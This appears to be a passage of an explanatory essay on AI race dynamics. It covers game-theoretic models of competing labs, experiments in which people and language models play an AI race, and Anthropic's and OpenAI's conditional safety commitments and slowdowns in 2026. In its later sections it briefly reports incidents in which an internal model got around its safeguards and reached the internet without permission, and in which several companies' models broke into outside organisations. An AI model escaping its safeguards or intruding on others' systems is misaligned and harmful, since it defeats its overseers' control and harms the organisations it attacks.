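Gan's model of three racing labs, mentioned in the first section, shows how much harm this freedom can do. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute to safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and leaves the rest for customers. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no disaster, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win it.

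The stakes in the model become clear from how much a lab asks in return for a month's delay. Slower development usually leaves more time for safety research, so a month of delay removes some of the total hazard. Each lab accepts the delay only if it removes at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent a month. If all the labs followed a common rule, they would accept a delay that removed only 0.25 percent. The gap has two sources:

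- Each lab counts only its own third of the harm from the hazard it creates. This raises the requirement from 0.25 percent to 0.75.
- A month's lead takes winning chances from the other two labs, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

When the labs race, they put 50 percent of compute into capability research. The dangerous stretch of development, which is the same as in Gan's single-lab scenario, then takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of disaster. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they put 0.06 percent into capability research, take 69 months, and face a 5.8 percent chance of disaster. It would be hard to get that rule accepted, but if a common rule could delay the endpoint by at most 12 months, the best one would leave a 47 percent chance of disaster.

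### How labs offset a safety promise

As described in the first section, labs speed up when they all have to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. They still ask for 8.3 percent in return for a month's delay, because the promise changes neither the prize nor the discount rate. But better safety knowledge has already removed part of the hazard, so a month's delay now removes less of it, and the labs speed up because doing so is less dangerous.

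| Safety share at every lab | Capability research when labs race | Chance of disaster if capability research stayed at 50% | Chance of disaster when labs race | Chance of disaster under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

(The third column is an original calculation from Gan's formulas.)

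The labs' faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. Gan finds a similar offset, of 26 to 34 percent, when safety research becomes more productive and the labs' safety shares stay fixed. This is risk compensation again, but here it only reduces the benefit. A 25 percent safety share still lowers the chance of disaster by 21 percentage points, and the labs finish about two months sooner than before.

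However, the labs can't speed up further in the last row. With 25 percent of compute in safety and 75 percent in capability research, they have nothing left for customers, who previously got 45 percent. This has no downside for the labs in Gan's model, which leaves out revenue from customers before the end of the race. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of a large safety promise than the model predicts. Leaving out the revenue also makes the model understate what the promise would cost.

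In Gan's paper on a single lab, moving compute from customers to safety cut the chance of disaster from 75 to 51 percent. The lab had no rival, so nothing offset the safety work. To be sure of the full benefit, a regulator of competing labs would also have to hold their speed fixed. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't do this.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model doesn't explain why labs race as fast as they do, because Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of compute into capability research and chooses κ to produce that figure. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, as does a 40 percent chance of disaster under government-capped risk, which Gan uses to set how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that three quarters of the hazard falls in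 the second half of the capability scale, which at full speed takes only the last three months.

The fitted κ is not absurd, since it gives a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. But the assumed racing speed determines only the product of κ and π, so a small prize that depends heavily on speed fits as well as a large one that depends on it less. The method also fails if the dangerous stretch takes less than about 13 months at full speed. No value of κ then leads the labs to choose 50 percent, because finishing sooner reduces exposure to danger so much.

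Gan also asks what would happen if only one cause of the race disappeared. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would put 0.33 percent of compute into capability research, and the chance of disaster would be 12 percent. If each lab instead counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the labs would put in 3.1 percent, and the chance of disaster would be 33 percent. Either change alone would lower the chance of disaster far more than a 25 percent safety share does. The two causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the harm it does will accept a lot of danger for a better chance at the prize.

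If every lab kept a promise to publish all its capability findings immediately, both would disappear. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make every lab's systems more dangerous at the same time. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, a delay before publication would bring back part of the race, labs could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published.

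### When only one lab slows down

If one lab commits to cutting its capability research to the common-rule share and the other two remain free to respond, they cut theirs from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of disaster falls to 57 percent, as the first section reported. If the lab makes a milder commitment, to 10 percent, its rivals go down only to 46, and the chance of disaster is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three went down to 10.

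Unlike in the small AGI race above, the rivals in Gan's model slow down only because one lab's caution changes their odds of winning. That caution also makes everyone more likely to survive, but this raises the value of careful and fast development in the same proportion, so it doesn't change what a rival wants to do.

A month's lead is worth most to a lab with a middling chance of winning, which in the baseline is exactly one third. If one lab almost drops out, each of the others has nearly a one-half chance of winning, and a further month's lead is worth about 10 percent less to them.

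Rivals respond to a *small* step back by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps even if it doesn't win, where N is the number of labs. They speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows down. With three it is 3, which is the baseline ratio, so a very small step back has no effect on rivals. With five it is 15. A lab with many rivals therefore has less reason to expect them to follow its example.

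Labs also race harder to begin with when there are more of them. The chance of disaster from racing is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although they split a fixed pool of resources between the firms. In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute, and the hazard per lab shrinks as labs are added. If the hazard per lab stays the same instead, labs may do less capability research as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

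### If disaster is less likely

Many people would reject a 75 percent chance of disaster as a starting point. Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25 percent chance of disaster at full speed and chooses κ again so that racing labs still put half their compute into capability research.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
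| Capability research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Hazard reduction a racing lab asks for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same, as a multiple of the common rule's requirement | 33 | 6.9 |
| Capability research if the prize didn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Capability research if labs counted all their own hazard | 3.1% | 3.1% |

A common rule now lowers the chance of disaster by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize also matters less. Making it independent of speed slows the labs more than making each lab count its full hazard does in the 75 percent case, but less in the 25 percent case. When the danger is lower, labs have less reason to be careful, so less competition for the prize is needed to explain the same racing speed.

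Gan calculates the effect of higher safety shares for the 75 percent case only, but the formulas imply almost the same offset here. The hazard and what the labs demand in return for a month's delay shrink by about the same factor, so a 25 percent safety share again leads them to put 75 percent of compute into capability research. The chance of disaster falls from 25 percent to about 15 percent, rather than the 12 percent it would reach at their old speed.

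The calibration fails at still lower levels of danger. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and disregard for other labs' losses are enough to make labs race faster than Gan assumes, even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of 5 to 10 percent, as Gan notes, though these estimates don't assume development at full speed. Someone who starts from these estimates can't use this model to work out how much competition for the prize adds to the danger.

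## Experiments with people and language models

In the earlier sections' models, developers always calculate their best replies. Real people may not, and two experiments published in 2026 tested how people and language models play a small AI race.

### A race for a prize of 100

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company in one race against another participant.

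In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned units worth 2 pence each. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. Its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

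The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90, depending on the version of the experiment. A player who finished second kept the earnings from each round and faced no setback. After every round, the players saw each other's moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

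The payoffs in each round come from the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two companies share a market worth 4 units a round in proportion to their speeds, and safety work costs a company 1 unit. Two safe companies earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each. An unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, so it earns 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 against a safe competitor.

### Two fixed strategies and two copiers

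Domingos and Han analyse the race with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's choice from the previous round, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The table shows a player's expected earnings from the whole race at each maximum risk.

| Player | Rival | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
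| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Copier, safe start | Always unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Copier, unsafe start | Always safe | 109.0 | 101.8 | 97.4 |
| Copier, unsafe start | Copier, safe start | 86.8 | 61.6 | 46.6 |

(The last three rows are original calculations from the same payoffs.)

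Take the two fixed strategies first, and call the maximum risk p:

1. Two safe players tie and get 50 + 9 = 59 each. A player who switches to always unsafe wins the prize and earns 2.4 a round, which is worth 121.6(1 − p) after allowing for the setback. Staying safe is at least as good if p is 0.515 or more.
2. Two unsafe players get 68(1 − p) each. A player who switches to always safe loses the race and gets 5.4. Staying unsafe is at least as good if p is 0.921 or less.

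Both pairs are therefore equilibria when p is between 0.515 and 0.921. Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones whenever p exceeds 0.132, which includes this whole range, so the players could get stuck in the worse equilibrium, where both are unsafe.

When players can copy each other, a pair of always-safe players is no longer an equilibrium, because either could choose Unsafe once, win by half a step and face almost no risk. Even at a maximum risk of 0.90, this brings 97.4 units instead of 59. A copier that starts safe responds to an unsafe opening by choosing Unsafe in the second round, which cancels the lead. The two then take turns being unsafe, and the player who opened unsafe can expect only 46.6 units. Two safe-start copiers therefore form an equilibrium at 0.90.

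At a maximum risk of 0.90, playing always unsafe is also no longer a best reply to itself. Against an always-unsafe rival, a safe-start copier stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it never faces a setback and earns 16.6, instead of the 6.8 it would earn by also playing always unsafe. By an original calculation, a pair of safe-start copiers is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 0.65, and a pair of always-unsafe players is an equilibrium when it is no higher than 0.76.

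These results hold only among the four strategies. A player who stays safe for four rounds, chooses Unsafe in the fifth and then returns to Safe would earn 61.3 against a safe-start copier at 0.90, slightly more than 59. The race has a one-in-five chance of ending before the copier can respond.

### When copying protects safety

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study which strategies spread when players imitate those who do better. In their model, the first company to complete a given number of steps wins the race, and unsafe companies face a setback themselves. The effect of copying depends on the size of the prize relative to the revenue companies earn during the race.

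If the prize is much larger than that revenue, companies with the experiment's speeds are jointly better off safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. But safe strategies spread only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 0.78. The factor of 3 comes from how companies split the prize. An unsafe company wins all of it against a safe rival and half on average against an unsafe one, while a safe company wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Adding copiers makes no difference, because an unsafe company gets ahead in the first round and the copier never catches up. With five companies in a race, the risk needed for safe strategies to spread rises to 0.94.

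If the prize is so remote that only revenue matters, a copier loses very little in the first round. Without monitoring, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that always-safe companies spread against always-unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.64, and copiers do so when it is above 0.25. However, their payoffs include no setback for the copier, even though it is unsafe in almost every round against an unsafe rival. If the copier faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would be 0.50. Companies would also jointly prefer safety above that level, so copying would still help considerably.

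The experiment is closer to the first case. Its prize is worth about 11 units a round, compared with a market of 4.

Later work on regulation lets companies respond to a regulator instead of a rival. In a model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, private regulators first decide whether to invest in good tests. Companies see that choice, and a conditional company develops safely only if its regulator has invested. The model compares two ways in which a government could pay the regulators:

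- *A bounty for each unsafe company caught.* A good regulator facing conditional companies has nothing to catch, so it loses what it spent on tests. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe.
- *A payment that the regulator loses if it misses an unsafe company.* With a payment of 1.2 and a testing cost of 1, a good regulator facing conditional companies earns 0.2, while one without tests earns nothing. Investing now pays.

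In Bova and colleagues' main example, a good regulator catches 60 percent of unsafe companies. A bounty of 1.2 would fail even if every company were always unsafe, because the regulator would earn only 0.72 on average. A larger bounty would fix this, but no bounty works against companies that become safe as soon as someone can catch them.

### What people did

Before the experiment, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 0.90 than at 0.60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. Their choices among gambles before the race didn't predict how they acted during it.

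The experimenters added the 0.10 version after seeing that behaviour differed from their model's predictions. Its participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. But the three versions ran one after another, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed participants at 0.10 and 23 percent at 0.60. The difference between risk levels isn't statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

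This is far from the evolutionary model's prediction. When players reliably imitate success, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at low risk and almost none at a risk of 0.90. The model comes closest to the data when imitation is so weak that a player adopts a strategy earning 50 units more with a probability of 62 percent, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. Participants also played only one race, so they had little chance to learn which strategies did well.

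The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters hadn't registered in advance. They cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

| What had happened | Odds of choosing Unsafe | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 2.4 times as high | p < 0.001 |
| The player was one step further behind, after both chose Safe | 1.3 times as high | p = 0.048 |
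| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 1.3 times as high | p < 0.05 |

The first figure means, for example, that someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 70 percent of the time after the rival makes an unsafe move.

The effect may be smaller than this. Domingos and Han had also planned a regression in advance to test risk attitudes, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, if a player had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.3, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The multiplier was 1.8 in the full exploratory model. Part of that larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than responses to the rival's last move.

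The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result isn't significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. One reason may be that people who like choosing Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which would hide some of the pressure on players who are behind. In the full model, the first-round result also weakens, to 1.2 times the odds (p < 0.1). Domingos and Han describe all these results as associations, not causal effects.

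Still, participants did seem to react to each other, roughly as the pacing model assumes when its follower races if behind. But that follower responds only to its own position, while participants also seemed to respond to their rival's last move. If so, they were using history-dependent strategies rather than reactive rules.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. Their main comparison covers seven models, with 60 players each. Most are small, cheap versions rather than their makers' strongest models, although the paper's title uses the word "frontier". The table shows how often five of the seven chose Unsafe at each maximum risk.

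| Player | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The other two models were Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe in 22 percent of the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

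GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did but played quite differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe far less often than people, although the rival's last move carried 51 percent of the weight in predicting its choices.

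The models' play was also less varied than people's. A clustering program found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds. People followed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's players fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's fell into three. This is partly expected, because sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. But it means that a researcher who replaces a human sample with repeated runs of one model loses much of the variety in how people play.

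Another problem is that instructions can change the results almost completely. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious or fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk tolerance barely correlated with Unsafe play (−0.015). Researchers who assign such personalities may therefore be measuring the effect of their own instructions.

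It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The most detailed test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. This shows that a sensible-looking choice is poor evidence of understanding, though the other models may not have made the same mistakes.

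Two of the models also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and larger groups also changed the payoffs. Two safe companies earn 1 unit each per round, while five safe companies lose 0.2 each, because they split the same market and each still pays for safety. We therefore can't use these differences to isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

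When GPT-5 nano had no assigned personality, players in last place chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time and leaders 20 percent, which resembles the exploratory result for people. With bolder personalities, leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who choose Unsafe tend to become leaders.

Language models are useful for testing an experiment's instructions and finding versions worth running with people. They cannot yet replace human participants, let alone the companies those participants represent.

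### The missing experiment

Participants in both experiments could react in every round, and none could bind themselves to a plan. The results are therefore evidence about how people react, but not about whether committing would have made them safer.

The risk was also private. An unsafe rival could take the prize but couldn't cause the other player a setback, and anyone could escape the danger by finishing second. Finishing second gives no protection when developers share the danger. The prize was worth £2, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how executives behave with billions at stake. Han is an author of all four works discussed in this section, so they don't independently confirm one another.

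Domingos and Han suggest testing commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns next. Simply adding fixed plans to their race wouldn't be a good test, because the prize of 100 makes even the smallest lead so valuable that a player can profit by undercutting a safe rival at all three risk levels, whether the rival follows a fixed plan or copies the player's moves.

A better experiment would use two games in which theory predicts that letting players react has opposite effects on safety. In the two-quarter game from the first section, players build a common safety stock, and each should put in 13 units in the first quarter under fixed plans but only 10 if they can react. In the capability race with a common hazard of 3 percent a year, level players should race under fixed plans but may manage to pace if they can react. If reacting lowered contributions in the first game and slowed the race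 in the second, that would be good evidence for the theory. If it had the same effect on safety in both, the theory would be missing something important about people.

In each game, the experimenter would randomly assign participants to one of three groups, all running at the same time:

- *Reacting:* players see the current state before every choice.
- *Planning:* both players submit a complete schedule at the start, and a computer carries it out.
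- *Choosing blind:* players choose in every round but learn nothing about their rival or the common stock until the end.

The first two groups differ in two ways, because planners can neither change their minds nor respond to what they see. The third group, which chooses blind, helps separate these two effects. In theory, blind players and planners should behave the same way. If blind players do less safety work, then being bound to a plan matters in itself, perhaps because people are tempted to put off costly work.

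All groups should play several races against new partners, so that participants can learn. The spread of behaviour in Domingos and Han's data suggests that detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in Unsafe play would take at least 135 participants per group, and more because the two players in a race influence each other. A fourth group, in which one player publishes a binding plan before the other chooses, would test first-mover commitment. In the two-quarter game, that player should promise only 5.9 units a quarter. The experiment would show whether the other player really makes up most of the difference or does less out of resentment.

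## Fixed and conditional promises in developers' safety policies

The players in those experiments had no way to bind themselves. AI companies try to do so by publishing safety policies, which set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic's best-known promise lasted from September 2023 to February 2026, when the company replaced it with promises that depend on what its rivals do.

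### From a fixed pledge to conditional ones

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It repeated this promise in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that each capability level required particular safeguards, and that the company had committed to pause if it fell behind on them. A pause therefore depended on what Anthropic found out about its own models. The company now says that the promise applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

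A developer gives up little by keeping a promise like this while its models are far from dangerous, but much more once they get close. The developer is therefore more tempted to drop the promise over time, as is any first mover that has announced a plan.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations alone. It makes three narrower promises instead:

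| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Clear | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Strong | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay until it does |
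| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises resemble the pacing profile in Fudenberg and Koh's race, in which a leader may slow down until its rival catches up and the two then pace together. But Anthropic promises to hold back alongside a rival only if the rival is careful too, so it is free to decide whether to hold back if a careless rival catches up. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the three promises don't cover.

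The promises also depend on what Anthropic can find out. A rival can't trick Anthropic into waiting by hiding its progress, because Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence of a lead. For the same reason, secrecy among its rivals releases Anthropic from the promise. The second promise can also be canceled by a single careless competitor. If four relevant competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it is only 41 percent. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, calls that offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

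If every developer adopted the second promise, they could all be careful because the others were, but they could also all be careless without breaking it. The promise can keep developers careful, but somebody has to be careful first.

Much also depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July. It now says that the second test isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and this vagueness gives it a lot of room to decide when the promise applies.

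### OpenAI's permission to adjust

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, the company said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

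1. confirm that the risks had really changed
2. say publicly that it was making an adjustment
3. judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the other developer's.

Anthropic's second promise would make it more careful when its rivals are careful, while OpenAI's clause lets it be less careful when a rival is careless. Both therefore make safety efforts strategic complements. The fourth condition prevents a downward spiral, because if every developer had the same clause and obeyed it, none could use it to become less careful than the least careful developer, though they could all come close.

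The third condition is stricter for some kinds of danger than for others. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a second such model adds little danger, so OpenAI could relax its own safeguards against misuse and still meet the condition. The condition is much harder to meet when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own models, because each careless developer adds a separate hazard.

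Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more basic objection that the framework isn't much of a commitment anyway, because it is so vague about how much assurance OpenAI needs. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate compliance document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

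OpenAI has also promised to devote at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety, with no condition about what rivals do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the promise in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, had earlier claimed that OpenAI wasn't keeping it. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right without seeing how OpenAI used its computers and what it counted as safety work.

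### Does it help to hold back alone?

Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

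The models in earlier sections only partly support this. If danger depends only on the most advanced AI system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race, one firm's pause makes nobody safer when a rival will never pause. In Gan's model, where every lab creates its own hazard, one lab's restraint makes everyone safer even if its rivals can respond.

The events of 2026 look more like Gan's model in this respect. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents, several of them during security tests, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each broke into outside organisations. Better controls at any one company could have prevented its own incidents, whatever the other three did. Kaplan's argument applies better to misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model that is good enough. It also applies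 better to pauses than to safeguards, since a company can often tighten its controls without falling behind its rivals. Anthropic's policy reflects some of this, because the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals include keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development work.

Critics mostly object that the change devalued promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI labs worthless. They ask why anyone else should commit if Anthropic can't. If Anthropic meant to pause only if others did, it could have said so in 2023. Rivals, employees and governments that relied on the old promise now have reason to trust the new ones less.

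This damage matters even if Anthropic is right about pausing alone, because conditional promises depend on trust too. Anthropic's promise to match rivals that meet its standard gives them a reason to meet it only if they believe Anthropic will keep its word. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to help oversee the company, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Rivals therefore can't count on the promise lasting beyond the next revision.

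The new policy does make one argument for going ahead more visible. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high but proceeds partly because its own models add little to it, it must explain how it compares with its competitors. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The old promise had the advantage that anyone could see what would break it.

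### Slowing down in 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026, and each attributed this to the state of its own safety work rather than to a rival's actions. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month.

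On 30 November, in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires most of its abilities.) He said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, making up for some of the lost time.

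This delay doesn't depend on rivals, so it avoids the main weakness of the February policy, but it does depend on Anthropic's opinion of its own progress. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start. The delay wasn't entirely new either, because Anthropic had told prospective investors in an October filing that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, since a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. However, the filing doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything in future.

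Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the nearest real case to a leader that lets others catch up. The November delay seems a smaller sacrifice, since Anthropic had released new products three weeks before it announced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

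### A waiting period between models

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work can continue during the wait. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The rule would have little effect at the current pace of development but a large one if AI ever builds its own successors within days, the situation Amodei fears most. If each generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 percent to that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds between a third and a half. The true effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working with older models. If AI builds its successors within days and each generation needs help from the one before, a 14-day wait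 limits development to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to four.

Qi claims that compulsory waits can backfire, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs in the paper. In Qi's model, two firms improve their systems until they announce them, and then have to wait before release without improving them further. Qi concludes that the firms will announce earlier and release worse systems. But a wait that applies to everyone reduces every possible profit by the same proportion, so it doesn't change when a firm wants to announce. Both firms would release the same systems as before, only later.

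A more likely problem with Amodei's rule is that a developer decides when training has finished and which work counts as safety research. It could make the clock irrelevant by declaring a model finished early and then making it more capable under another name.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and requiring safeguards before each new threshold. They also asked for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Neither company offered to slow down if the other did. A private deal of that kind between competitors might break antitrust law, which is another reason both want governments to set the rules.

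### Letting evaluators in

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman then pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case so far of one developer publicly matching another's promise.

By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they hide. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators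 could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Each evaluator gets access to what its assessment needs. Apollo's team will stay for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

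The two companies have therefore matched each other more in name than in substance. Their rivals would find this hard to tell because they would need to read the terms of each agreement. METR is inside both companies and could compare the agreements better than anyone, though confidentiality may limit what it can say.

OpenAI may not have been responding to Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and its signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. If the accord explains OpenAI's move, the move shows what a simultaneous commitment can achieve, not that one company's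 example makes others follow.

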